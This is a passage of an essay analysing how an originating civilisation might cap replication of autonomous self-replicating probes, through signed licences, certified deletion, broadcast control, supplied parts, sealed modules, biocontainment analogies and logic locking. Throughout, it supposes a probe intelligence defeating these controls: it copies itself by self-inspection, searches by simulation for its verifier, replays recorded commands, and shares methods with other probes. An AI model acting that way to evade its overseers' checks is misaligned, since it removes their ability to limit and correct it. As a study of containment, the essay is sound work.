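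Programs with random outputs are more promising. Ben-David and Sattath constructed a quantum token that lets its holder sign a single message of their choice. An origin could give P such a token so that P could issue one licence without waiting for a message from home, but a probe with no verifier would not need that licence.

The origin could even design a program that produced a different working probe design each time, chosen at random from an enormous number. If the one-time property held perfectly, P could never obtain a second design, but it could store the first and build from it a thousand times. The origin needs to limit how often P can use the result, and a one-time program limits only how often P can run the program.

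### Proof that a text is gone

Certified deletion is the one method that can prove a recipient has given up some information. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare it to lending someone a locked safe. If the borrower returns the safe intact, the owner knows the borrower can never read its contents, even if the key later becomes public. The comparison assumes the borrower never had the safe and the key at the same time.

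The usual method works with qubits, each of which can store a bit in one of two ways. Reading a qubit in the way the sender stored it gives the right bit. Reading it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the original. To encrypt a one-bit message m, the sender does the following:

1. Choose random bits x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and store each in its own qubit, the first way if θᵢ = 0 and the second way if θᵢ = 1, where the θᵢ are also random.
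2. Combine all the xᵢ for which θᵢ = 0 with exclusive-or, and use the result to disguise m.
3. Send the qubits, the disguised message, and an encrypted list of the θᵢ.

To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit the second way and sends back the results, which the sender checks wherever θᵢ = 1. The recipient doesn't know the list, so the only safe way to pass the check is to read practically all the qubits the second way. This destroys the bits that disguise m, so the recipient can't recover m with a key obtained afterwards. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, which appeared in October 2026, describes a method that needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit for long texts. Earlier methods with the same strong guarantee needed more qubits per bit as the security level rose, so a ten-billion-bit blueprint might have taken more than a trillion qubits.

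Certified deletion does not help here, because P needs the key to build P1 before it deletes anything. In the test that defines security, as *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) sets it out, the recipient receives the key only after producing a valid certificate. Cheng and Guo (2025), in *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion*, show what a recipient with the key can do, using an example with eight qubits. The key reveals that the first, second, sixth and seventh qubits hold the bits that disguise the message. The recipient reads these the first way and gets 1, 0, 1 and 1, which combine to 1 and reveal m. It reads the other four the second way and gets everything the sender will check, so it can still send a valid certificate of deletion after reading the message.

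Cheng and Guo propose a version in which reading the message spoils the certificate. It works only half the time for an honest reader, and they argue that a perfect version is impossible. Even a perfect version would not help here, because a valid certificate would prove that P had never read the blueprint, and the origin sent L1 so that P would read it. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) discusses a related technique for taking back a user's ability to evaluate a function. The origin could use something like it to take back P's ability to decrypt, but P would keep whatever it had already decrypted.

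Certified deletion would help if the origin changed its mind before issuing the first licence. P could destroy its encrypted blueprint and send home a certificate, and the origin would know that P could not build from that blueprint even if the key later leaked.

Once P has read the blueprint, the origin can only rely on P to erase the plain text after each build. The eraser, the part of P that does this, is enforcement in the same sense as the verifier. It may well be worth having as a second safeguard against accidents, but a captor could disable it along with the verifier, and a probe that redesigned itself could leave out both. A probe that kept the text could also send it by radio to every other probe in range, including those whose erasers had always worked.

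## Why a probe's own body reveals its design

Suppose P never receives a licence, so it never decrypts its blueprint and no plain text leaks. P's own body is still a second record of how to build a probe. An instrument could examine P part by part and record its structure, and a constructor could build a probe from that record.

A constructor turns a description into a machine, and an analyser does the reverse. Write N for the analyser:

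N + X → N + X + I(X)

Here is what it does to P, leaving out the encrypted blueprint, which plays no part:

N + (D + V + R) → N + (D + V + R) + I(D + V + R)

None of this uses the blueprint key. P can delete V from the new description, just as it could from a decrypted one. Premise 3 requires only that the probe can obtain a description, whether from a file or with a measuring instrument. Encryption therefore protects the origin only if no analyser can read a real probe.

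### Laing's self-inspecting automata

In 1976 and 1977 Richard Laing showed that a machine can, in principle, reproduce by examining itself. His automata are chains of simple units, which he compared to large molecules. One chain slides along another, and the units act on each other where they touch. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one version with ten kinds of program unit, including one that writes a 1, one that moves the chain a step left, and one that cuts a chain.

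The self-inspecting automaton has four sections: a special-purpose constructor, a general-purpose constructor, a destroyer, and a stretch that can hold anything else. It starts with no stored description of itself. It reproduces like this:

1. The special-purpose constructor builds four temporary machines: an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies every unit in the parent's four sections. The inferrer uses the results to direct the new constructor, which builds an emitter.
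3. The emitter produces a description of the parent.
4. The new destroyer removes the emitter, and the parent's own destroyer removes the four temporary machines.
5. The parent's general-purpose constructor builds the child from the description.
6. The parent's destroyer removes the description.

Two identical automata remain, and neither has a blueprint. Laing also worked out versions that act on each piece of information as soon as the analyser acquires it. These versions never hold a full description, so an origin could not rely on encrypting or erasing one.

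An old objection is that a machine's sensing organ cannot inspect itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study on self-replicating factories, answers that a machine could have several sensing organs and divide the work among them. Laing's automaton avoids the problem because its analyser is temporary, so the child needs only a copy of the constructor that makes the analyser. John Case's simpler example, retold in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is a transparent robot that looks at itself in a mirror, writes what it sees on a blackboard, and builds a copy from what it wrote. Because the description is outside the robot, the description does not have to contain itself.

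The NASA team still thought that a real replicator should probably work mainly from stored instructions, because the alternatives are more complex. An origin would presumably give P a blueprint for the same reason, but P could fall back on inspecting its own body if the blueprint was unreadable.

### Inferring a part that nobody can see

An analyser might fail to reach some part of the machine. James Thatcher, building on work by C. Y. Lee, showed that a machine can sometimes work out such a part from its effects. In Thatcher's design, a built-in circuit emits a description of the whole machine except the circuit itself. The circuit is so simple that the machine can work out its structure from its output. Suppose the circuit is a row of cells that each emit one bit. If the output is 1011, the row must consist of a "1" cell, a "0" cell and two more "1" cells. The machine adds the circuit's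 structure to the description, which is then complete.

In Laing's version, a built-in routine constructs a duplicate of everything in the machine except the routine itself. The machine then examines the incomplete duplicate, infers what routine must have produced it, and adds that routine to the duplicate.

Both methods need a designer who wants the machine to succeed. An origin that wanted to hide a part would choose one whose output revealed little about its structure. Many different circuits can give the same output, so P might learn only what the hidden part does. That is usually enough to replace a valve or a motor controller, because any part that does the same job will serve. P could watch a device that holds a secret key forever without learning the key, but an unverified copy does not need the origin's secrets.

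### A circuit copied by inspection

The best physical demonstration is a small one from a 2003 university course. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) describes three machines that Johns Hopkins University students designed and built for the course. Two of them copy a transistor circuit by scanning it. Each component has a black-and-white code. In the first machine, a reading head travels over the circuit and sends the codes to the circuit itself, which then opens the feeder that contains the matching component. The component slides down a ramp into its place in the copy. The second machine works in much the same way, with a moving table made from modified LEGO parts.

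The third machine follows von Neumann's design and works from a coded list of instructions, with three bits per line. Suthakorn and Chirikjian concluded from watching the students that inspection seemed simpler and more robust.

The demonstration covers very little of what P would have to do. People made the components, marked them with codes and loaded them into the feeders. The reading head never had to identify an unmarked part or look inside one. The machines copied only the control circuit, not the reading head, feeders or table. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compare this to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest.

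Such a circuit may not count as reproducing itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish self-reproduction from copying by the surroundings. A self-reproducer must have a code and a machine. Its offspring must inherit changes to the code and rebuild the machine from it, and removing the machine must stop the code from being copied. The student circuit seems to fail because it has no separate code, although it controls its own copying. The distinction hardly matters for licences, because a copy made by someone else's factory is still an extra probe.

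### Can sensors reach the inside?

George Friedman, research director of the Space Studies Institute, raised the main practical objection to self-inspection. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as accepting that it might work for automata that exist only as information, or for a machine whose parts all have serial numbers. But he could not conceive how sensors would reach the inside of a machine built by nanotechnology from "moles of parts", and the inside is most of the machine. Laing's chains avoid this problem because they have no inside. The same book adds that inspection is harder when a machine is more complex or cannot stop running during inspection.

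Friedman's numbers are daunting. A mole is about 6 × 10²³ parts, so an instrument that identified a billion parts per second would take 19 million years to get through one mole.

But P does not have to identify every part. A blueprint of ten billion bits cannot specify 6 × 10²³ parts one by one, because each bit would have to account for 60 trillion of them. Nearly all of the machine must therefore consist of repeated patterns, and an analyser could skip the repeats once it had recognised a pattern. NASA makes a similar comparison for people. An atom-by-atom description of a randomly assembled 100-kilogram body would take about 10²⁸ bits, whereas human chromosomes contain about 10¹⁰.

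The NASA team estimated that its lunar factory would need a replication program of no more than about 10¹² bits. Suppose P's design were that long, and an analyser had to record a thousand bits for each bit that mattered. At a million bits per second, the recording would take 32 years, far less time than building a probe.

A better objection is that measurements show what a part is but not how to make it. They might reveal the alloy in a turbine blade without revealing the temperature at which the factory hardened it. P would already have some of this knowledge from its factory's unencrypted instructions. It would have to learn the rest by experiment, and some of the engine's parts might take many attempts.

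### Taking apart a spare or a sibling

Friedman was thinking of sensors that look into a working machine. P could instead cut open a spare machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one of Laing's schemes, which starts with two identical machines, one active and one switched off. The active machine reads the inactive one twice and builds one new machine of each kind. In another scheme, the two machines take turns reading and copying each other. A switched-off machine also stays still, which makes it easier to inspect than a running one.

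P has no twin when it arrives at Barnard's Star, but it probably has spare parts and several copies of many components. It could cut up one motor and keep using the others. It also no longer needs its main engine, at least if it stays there, so the factory could take the engine apart without risking anything needed for building.

A spare part can even be used to make a mould. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports a proposal by Gregory Chirikjian for a factory on the Moon with an electromagnetic launcher too heavy to send from Earth. The factory would bring a few sample pieces, make moulds from them, and cast thousands of copies in lunar metal. A mould reproduces only the outer shape, so this would work for a bracket but not for a computer chip. For chips, P might use something like the X-ray method that Wheeler hopes will one day expose sabotage, since a complete map of a chip would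 also help P copy it.

Once the first licence lets P build a copy, P can study that copy as well as its own body. Suppose L1 arrives, P builds P1, and the eraser removes all the plain text as the origin intended. P can still measure each part of P1 before fitting it, record the order of assembly, and build P2 from those records without L2. Certified deletion would not prevent this even if it worked perfectly, because it covers the encrypted text and not the finished spacecraft.

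An exact copy of P would still have a verifier, so P would also have to discover which part to leave out. NASA's list of abilities for machines includes simulating another machine from its description. P could remove one component at a time from the description and simulate each version to see whether it starts building without a licence. With a million components and one simulation a minute, this would take about two years. The search would take much longer if P had to remove several components together.

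A captor has the easiest job, because it can dismantle P completely with its own instruments and does not need P to work afterwards. Friedman's objection gives real protection only to a probe that is too dense for anyone to open without ruining it, has no spares or duplicate parts, and has not yet received its first licence. Such a probe would be hard to maintain for the centuries it takes to build its first child.

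### Plans for repair

A probe that has to last for millennia must repair itself, so it needs a record of what each part should look like. The NASA team describes how a machine could compare its stored description with the results of an inspection, then repair or rebuild whatever has changed. The probe must be able to read that description, so if it repairs itself this way, it already has plans of its parts in plain text.

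The origin could encrypt the plan of each part under a separate key and release the key when the part failed. At Barnard's Star, P would wait twelve years for each key, possibly with a dead power supply. The keys would also add up. Suppose each part fails at random, once a century on average. The fraction of parts that have never failed after t years is

e^(−t/100)

That is 0.7% after 500 years and 0.005% after 1,000. P would have the plans of almost all its parts by the time it had built one probe. Meanwhile, it would learn how the parts fit together as it removed good ones to reach broken ones.

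Sending spares instead of plans would only give P more parts to measure. The origin could leave out the plans for equipment that P never has to repair, such as an engine it uses once. But a probe that moves on to another star after building a child needs its engine again and may well have to rebuild it first.

Repair also makes the verifier easier to find. The verifier will sometimes break, and a broken one might reject every genuine licence. To diagnose that fault, P has to know where the verifier is and what it does.

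### Designing a probe afresh

P might not need the origin's design. The origin's engineers worked out how to build a probe using laws of physics that no cipher can hide, and another mind of similar ability could do so again. The new design would not have to match the first, since even a heavier or slower probe would be an unverified copy if it could reproduce.

Experience on Earth suggests that this is difficult. In *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, Friedman (1996) complained that people often told him self-replication was easy, yet he could not find any researcher willing to build von Neumann's physical machine. He argued that assembling complex parts from a warehouse shelf is fairly easy, but starting from raw minerals is enormously harder. P's factory already turns ore into parts, so P would begin with that problem largely solved. It would also know that a self-replicating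 probe is possible and have one to examine.

Whether P could finish the job depends on how intelligent the origin made it. But limiting P's intelligence would not stop a captor, who could use its own designers.

AI systems can already work backwards from a finished program to its design. In 2026 a developer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of a 2009 video game, and 83% of its functions match the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It* (Koebler, 2026) reports that such work used to take teams of people years. Software is easier to reverse-engineer than hardware because a computer can read every byte of a program without taking anything apart and can immediately check each attempt against the original. P could test a rebuilt engine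 only by firing it, and a mistake might destroy years of work, though P would have centuries to try again.

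## Parts, signals and sealed modules that only the origin can supply

P might know the design of every part in its body and still be unable to build a copy alone. The origin could make each copy depend on something only the origin can supply, such as a stream of instructions, a component or a sealed device. Premise 2, that P's constructor can build an unverified probe, would then be false.

### Constructors that hold no plans

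Under broadcast control, the machine that does the building stores no plans and acts on commands as they arrive. Eric Drexler proposed this for nanotechnology in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Ralph Merkle developed it into a design. In Merkle's design, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, one central computer holds the plans and sends simple commands to many constructors at once. Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They can be small, the operator can switch them to a new product at any time, and they stop when the commands stop.

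Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus keeps the DNA and sends copies of single genes to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins from them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an experiment in which blocking the messages for one protein cut its production by 98%. The book attributes the safety of broadcast control to this separation of instructions from builders, since anyone who can withhold a vital resource from a replicator can stop it. This requires no verifier, because a constructor can't build anything without commands.

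Broadcasting commands does not by itself control the number of machines. In a design by the company Zyvex, self-replicating robotic arms all move together on the same signals. Their number doubles with each round of commands, reaching 2ᵏ after k rounds, until they cover the surfaces they stand on. To get exactly one new probe, the origin would have to address its commands to a single machine.

### Twenty years for an answer

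NASA's 1980 study considered running a lunar factory from Earth in this way. The answer to a question sent from the Moon arrives in less than three seconds, but a probe at a star ten light years away would wait twenty years.

The distance does little harm if the origin can send all the commands without hearing back. The first one takes ten years to arrive, and the rest follow as fast as the transmitter can send them. The trouble starts when a command depends on what has happened at the other end. Hein and Baxter expect the main challenge for a probe's AI to be adapting its design to the resources of each star system. If the origin did the adapting, P would have to report an unfamiliar ore or a cracked furnace and wait. Let B be the building time without delays, d the distance in light years, and n the number of questions that P can ask only after it has the answer to the previous one. Then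 the total time in years is

T = B + 2dn

With B = 500 and d = 10, twenty-five such questions double the time to 1,000 years. A thousand questions would extend it to 20,500 years, and building a starship from raw rock could easily raise more than a thousand.

The origin could send commands for every possible answer in advance. Twenty-five questions with two possible answers each would require up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, sequences of commands. A program that worked out the right sequence from P's reports would be far shorter, but if the origin sent it to P, P could build without further help. The same problem arises if the origin puts the program in a control station near P. Either the origin ships a station to every star, which takes a lot of resources, or the probes build the stations and so have the plans.

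The delay is tolerable if the origin only wants to be able to stop P. The rules for the *BattleBots* robot fights, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, require a machine to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. A probe could follow the same rule. The origin would see P's behaviour ten years late, and if it then stopped transmitting, P would lose the signal ten years after that. P would do twenty years of unwanted work, which is only 4% of the time needed to build a probe.

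But broadcast control works only if P keeps no record of the commands. Merkle's constructors have nowhere to store one, but P needs a lot of memory to navigate between stars and run a mine. It could record the commands that built P1 and replay them to build P2, as it could with commands from an obfuscated program. A captor could do the same. Broadcast control is therefore a weak safeguard for a machine that has to operate on its own, though it is a strong one for simple machines close to home.

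### Salt from Earth

A supplied part is a component that a probe needs for each copy but cannot make. Engineers often call it a vitamin. RepRap, a project for 3D printers that print many of their own parts, lists motors, microchips, power supplies, bolts and grease on its *Vitamin* page. Lacking even one such part is enough to stop replication. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a molecular factory might need only two kinds of input, acetylene and a single vitamin molecule. The Foresight Guidelines recommend broadcast control and artificial vitamins that exist in no natural environment.

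Ellery and Eiben worked out two cut-offs of this kind for self-replicating machines on the Moon. The first uses salt. The Moon has little sodium or chlorine, so Earth would supply them and could stop doing so. Without them, the machines could no longer make one type of magnet, clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, or the electrolyte they use to extract metals. The second uses tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which come from asteroid material at certain sites on the Moon. A central depot at the lunar south pole would distribute these elements. Without them, the machines could not make tool steel, another type of magnet, or the electrodes of their vacuum tubes. Either shortage would also stop the machines from making new electric motors.

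The salt cut-off would probably take effect slowly. Ellery and Eiben's chemistry recycles the salt, so a working factory could keep running until leaks had used up its stock, but a new factory would need its own stock. Ellery and Eiben point out that a central depot becomes a bottleneck as the machines multiply, and that the salt cut-off would not work on Mars.

In his 2022 paper on limiting replication, Ellery reviewed these safeguards and judged that only error correction would apply to an interstellar probe. A delivery from the origin to a star ten light years away would take about eighty years at the speed of the craft Freitas designed. The origin would have to send one for every copy, although it chose self-replication to avoid sending things. A local depot would not help, because P could do its own mining. The cut-offs work on the Moon because the Moon lacks certain elements and the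 machines cannot leave, but P can search for those elements throughout a planetary system and then travel to another.

Kragen Sitaker's *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (2016) lists two other forms of dependence. In the first, a person completes each robot by hand, for example by installing a fuse, which would not work at Barnard's Star because nobody is there. In the second, there are two types of machine, each able to build only the other. A single machine of type A can build any number of type B, but the numbers cannot grow exponentially unless both types are at work with the plans and materials they need. An origin that sent only type A would get steady production at one star and no spread beyond it. If it sent both types, the two would form a self-replicating system with no limit.

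### Hard to make rather than scarce

Where P can find every element, a supplied part has to be something P cannot make from them, and there are good candidates. NASA's study assumed a factory could make 90 to 96% of its own components and would get the rest from home, according to Marinko (2026) in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. He argues that the missing few percent are the hardest to make, and include semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Even the coating on a wire is usually a plastic that comes from a petrochemical industry, and a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Ellery, 2016) explains that the last few percent matter so much because a fully self-replicating factory has to make every one of its parts and every tool needed to make them.

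A supplied part such as a chip has an advantage over an encrypted blueprint, because P must decrypt the blueprint to use it but can use the chip without learning how to make one. The origin never has to send out the manufacturing method, and taking the chip apart would not reveal it.

P therefore lacks only the knowledge and tools to make the chip, and it can acquire both. It has centuries to experiment and a factory that can make new tools. An artificial vitamin molecule gives even less protection, because P could analyse a sample and look for a way to synthesise it.

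P might also find a substitute, since a design may require a particular chip even though another device could do the same job. Ellery and Eiben's machines would use vacuum tubes instead of chips, because tubes need only a few materials, all available on the Moon. They cite a simple processor, the 8051, with 2,200 logic gates, and put a modern computer at about 500 million. If each gate takes five tubes and each tube lasts 10,000 hours, a tube version of the 8051 would lose about one tube an hour, and a factory could replace them at that rate. The modern computer would lose about seventy a second. Ellery and Eiben avoid the problem by printing small neural networks instead of general-purpose processors. Such small networks probably could not run a starship, but an unverified copy needs only to fly, mine and build. The origin would therefore have to choose a part that P can neither copy nor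 do without.

### Who makes the sealed module?

A sealed module is a device built to hide its keys and logic from whoever holds it. The origin could put the verifier inside one, along with some function that every probe needs. P would lose that function if it removed the module, and the module would destroy its contents if P opened it.

But P1 needs a module too, and something has to make it. Suppose P does. Write K for the module and A for the constructor, as before:

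A + I(K) → A + I(K) + K

P then has I(K), the module's instructions, including its logic and any keys. It can edit them as it could edit the description of the verifier, and build a module that does the useful work and approves everything. The seal protects a finished module from someone who holds it, but P never has to open one.

The origin could hide I(K) inside a larger sealed box containing a small module factory. P would feed in materials and take out finished modules. But P1 also needs a box if it is to have children, so the box would have to be able to make boxes. That would make it a self-replicating machine with a blueprint inside, and the origin would be relying on the seal alone to keep that blueprint secret. Anyone who opened a single box, at any star, could build as many modules as they liked.

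The remaining possibility is that the origin makes all the modules and P carries a supply.

### A thousand modules, a thousand probes

Suppose P leaves home with 1,000 modules, counting the one it runs on, and no probe can make or replace one. When a probe builds a child, it installs one module and hands over some of its spares. Let mᵢ be the number of modules that probe i holds. Building moves modules from one probe to another but never creates any, so for a population of N probes

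m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≤ 1,000

Every working probe holds at least one, so N cannot exceed 1,000.

If each parent shares its stock as evenly as possible with its child, there are 512 probes after nine rounds. Of these, 488 have two modules each, including their own, and 24 have only their own. In the tenth round, the 488 each build one more probe, which brings the total to 1,000, and then growth stops everywhere.

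This limit is better than anything a signature can provide, because it holds even if every verifier fails. An unverified copy still uses up a module, and the module need not check anything. Probes can salvage modules from defunct probes, but that does not raise the total number of modules.

In exchange, the origin gives up unlimited growth. A thousand probes could occupy only one in every 100 million of the galaxy's stars. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* proposes a design with this kind of limit for use in the solar system. Each probe would make 47 kilograms of a 70-kilogram copy from asteroid material, and Earth would supply the computers, sensors, solar cells and other electronics. Replication ends when these run out. Counting only launch costs, the design becomes cheaper than ordinary probes after about 17 copies, or only seven if the probes could make 75% of each copy's mass instead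 of 70%.

According to the same paper, the parts hardest to replicate, such as microchips, tend to be light, so an origin could supply a very large stock. If a module weighed one milligram, 100 billion of them, one for every star, would weigh 100 tonnes, less than a quarter of the mass of the package that Freitas's craft would land. An origin that wanted exactly one probe per star could limit the number of probes this way and still supply enough modules for every star.

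The modules would be hard to keep in working order. Marinko points out that engineers have almost no data on machines older than about fifty years, and that radiation and slow diffusion damage materials even in storage. Modules for distant stars might wait millions of years before a probe installed them. Installed modules also wear out. If each lasted 1,000 years in use, a stock of 1,000 would provide a million years of operation, enough to run 1,000 probes for 1,000 years or ten probes for 100,000. If a probe is lost with its spares, its whole branch of the family is lost too.

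### Chips in an attacker's hands

The limit of 1,000 also fails if someone can get round the module, and how hard that is depends on what the module does. If it performs a physical task that nothing else can do, a captor has to manufacture another one. But if its only special feature is a secret key, a captor who extracts the key once can imitate the module with ordinary hardware in any number of probes.

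Keys are hard to protect from someone who holds the chip. In 2025 several academic groups attacked Intel and AMD server processors that are supposed to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. They placed inexpensive hardware between the processor and its memory and read or altered the data passing through it. In some cases they recovered the keys that a processor uses to prove it is genuine. Intel and AMD said these products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access.

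Other chips, such as those in bank cards, do have to resist tampering by the people who carry them, and they are harder to open. But their makers expect to replace them every few years, and a bank can cancel a stolen card. A module at Barnard's Star would have to withstand attack for centuries, and the origin would learn of a break six years late. The origin would do better to rely on a module that is hard to manufacture than on one whose contents must stay secret.

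### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have built both kinds of safeguard, checks and dependences, into living replicators and measured how often they fail. The US National Institutes of Health recommends that fewer than one engineered cell in 100 million should escape, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*, which describes a yeast that depends on an artificial amino acid. (Amino acids are the building blocks of proteins.)

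A kill switch destroys the cell under certain conditions. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that carries a toxin and can make the antidote only when it receives an artificial amino acid. Escapers appeared about once in 71,000 cell divisions, far more often than the recommended limit. A cell can escape by breaking the switch, for instance through a mutation that disables the toxin. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* criticises kill switches generally because the cells live by default and the switches rely on circuits of several components that can be disabled. P's verifier also relies on components that can be disabled, but a probe that waits for a licence does not copy by default.

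The alternative is to make the cell depend on a substance it cannot make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a therapeutic gut bacterium that cannot make thymidine, a component of DNA. It lives in the gut, where thymidine is available, and dies within 72 hours elsewhere. Withholding an ordinary nutrient has the same drawback as withholding salt on Mars, because the nutrient is found in many places. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* notes that such cells can find the missing substance in their surroundings or get it from neighbouring cells.

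In 2015 two groups made *E. coli* depend on amino acids that do not occur in nature. Daniel Mandell, Marc Lajoie and colleagues redesigned essential proteins on a computer. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* explains that they altered six essential genes so that the proteins' cores needed an artificial amino acid very different in size and shape from the natural ones.

Alexis Rovner and colleagues used the genetic code to make cells depend on an artificial amino acid. The three-letter sequence TAG normally tells a cell to stop building a protein, but in the strain they worked with, it could stand for the artificial amino acid instead. According to *Genetic Code Expansion*, their best strain had TAG at crucial points in three essential genes, so it could not complete any of the three proteins without the artificial amino acid. The strain grew well when supplied with it,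 and the group detected no cells that could grow without it.

Three altered genes should be much safer than one, because a cell would have to repair all of them, but a single mutation might still rescue all three proteins at once. The cell reads its genes with small molecules called transfer RNAs, and a mutation in one of these can make the cell read TAG as a natural amino acid everywhere. Rovner's group therefore also deleted certain transfer RNA genes from the strain. An origin would have to look for similar single changes that could defeat several of its own safeguards.

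Later work extended the method to other species. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reports strains of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that need an artificial amino acid. After 15 days without it, fewer than 3.67 cells per ten billion had escaped this dependence.

If probes made 100 billion copies across the galaxy, a failure rate at the recommended limit of one in 100 million would produce 1,000 unverified probes. The *Bacillus* result is an upper limit, and a rate equal to it would produce 37. Both rates are low, but far above the target of one failure in ten trillion copies. Biologists could test whether a strain meets that target. If no cell escapes out of n, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would need to test 30 trillion cells and find no escapes. That many cells fit in roughly 30 litres of dense culture, but nobody could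 test 30 trillion probes.

Bacteria are also an unusually favourable case because they do not redesign themselves. A bacterium that lacks an artificial amino acid cannot find out what is missing. It can only mutate at random, and it would probably need several new enzymes to make the substance itself, each useless without the others. Natural selection rarely preserves a useless step long enough to reach the next one. A probe that can design machines can work out what the missing part does, plan all the steps towards making it, and carry out those that bring no benefit until the last is complete. It can then send the method by radio to other probes. Chemists have already done this kind of work to produce the artificial amino acids, which trillions of starving bacteria could not make.

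## Building the check into parts the probe cannot do without

An origin could also make the probe depend on its own verifier, which would not require sending anything. So far, V has been treated as a separate item in P's blueprint, which P could delete while leaving the rest intact. If the circuits that check licences also helped to run the engine or the factory, a probe without them would not work. Premise 2, that a probe without a verifier is no harder to build than one with a verifier, would then be false. The origin would only have to make a probe without a verifier too hard to design, even if building one remained possible.

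### Controls in many places

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle discuss a danger that Peter Silcox saw in machines that reproduce by self-inspection. Such a machine copies its own body, including any damage. If random damage disabled the subsystem that prevented evolution, every later generation would lack it too. Freitas and Merkle answer that designers should spread the controls over many sites, so that a daughter built without them does not function. The Foresight Guidelines similarly recommend routing control signals throughout a device, so that its subassemblies cannot work independently.

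This helps with common causes, which ordinary redundancy does not. Suppose that losing any one of k checks also kills the daughter with probability d. An unverified copy then has to survive k losses, and its probability is roughly

p ≈ [f(1 − d)]ᵏ + g(1 − d)ᵏ

where, as before, f is the chance that one check fails by itself and g the chance that a single event disables them all. With four checks, f = 10⁻⁵, g = 10⁻⁹ and d = 0.9, p is about 10⁻¹³, which just meets the target of one failure in ten trillion copies. Without the lethal effect it would be 10⁻⁹. The calculation assumes that a daughter that survives one loss is no more likely than usual to survive the next.

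### Circuits that compute wrongly without a key

Chip designers have a problem much like the origin's. Many of them send their designs to outside factories, which could make extra chips and sell them. Logic locking makes a chip compute wrongly unless it holds a secret key. The designer loads the key into protected memory after the finished chips come back, so the factory never sees it. *Threats on Logic Locking*, by Azar, Kamali and colleagues, dates the technique to 2008.

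A simple lock adds exclusive-or gates to some of the wires. Take a circuit that computes a AND b, and add two key bits:

output = (a ⊕ k₁) AND (b ⊕ k₂)

The right key is 00, which leaves both inputs unchanged. Any other key flips at least one of them. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so trying them all becomes impractical as n grows.

But an attacker with the circuit diagram and one working chip does not have to try every key. In the small example, the inputs a = 1 and b = 1 should give 1, and only the key 00 produces that output, so a single test eliminates the other three keys. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, automated this with a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for an input for which two candidate keys give different outputs, the attacker tries that input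 on the working chip, and the solver discards every key that gives the wrong answer. The process repeats until no input distinguishes the remaining keys. The attack worked on all six locking schemes they examined and unlocked 418 of 441 circuits.

Designers responded with locks in which each test eliminates only one wrong key, or very few, but a wrong key then hardly ever causes an error. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, describe a scheme in which the designer protects c input patterns with k bits each. A wrong key corrupts a fraction c/2ᵏ of inputs, and when c is a power of two, the solver finds the right key within q tests with probability qc/2ᵏ. With k = 32 and c = 1, a wrong key causes one error in 4.3 billion inputs. Raising c to about a million increases the error rate to one in 4,096, but the solver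 then needs only a few thousand tests. Liu and colleagues proved that every locking scheme has this trade-off. Their design puts the errors where they do most damage to the programs the chip runs.

An attacker can also remove the lock. In one solver-resistant scheme, Anti-SAT, the lock's output is 0 whenever the chip works correctly, so replacing the lock with a constant 0 restores the original circuit. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, did this within minutes, partly by looking for wires with signals unusually skewed toward 0 or 1. Some later locks also alter the underlying circuit, so it is still wrong after the lock is removed. But according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026), removal remains a threat to newer designs that scramble the output throughout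 a run, because an attacker can tap the wires just before the scrambling.

AI has made the first step, understanding the circuit, much easier. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) gave AI agents lists of unnamed gates and asked for readable designs. A separate program proved that each accepted design behaved exactly like the gates. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 pairings of an AI model with a circuit. Rearranging the gates without changing what they computed made little difference, and the agents succeeded in 35 of 39 runs. Locking the circuits with secret keys was more effective. The agents never recovered the original design in eight runs on locked circuits, although one model, asked separately to guess the keys, was right in 69 of 120 attempts. An attacker without a working chip could not tell which guesses were right.

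P runs on a working chip, so it can use that chip to test its guesses at the key. If the key came with the licence instead, P would have to wait for L1 before it could test them. The lock also hides less from P than from a rival chip company. If P knows that a circuit multiplies numbers, it can build an ordinary multiplier instead of the locked one.

### Software that checks itself

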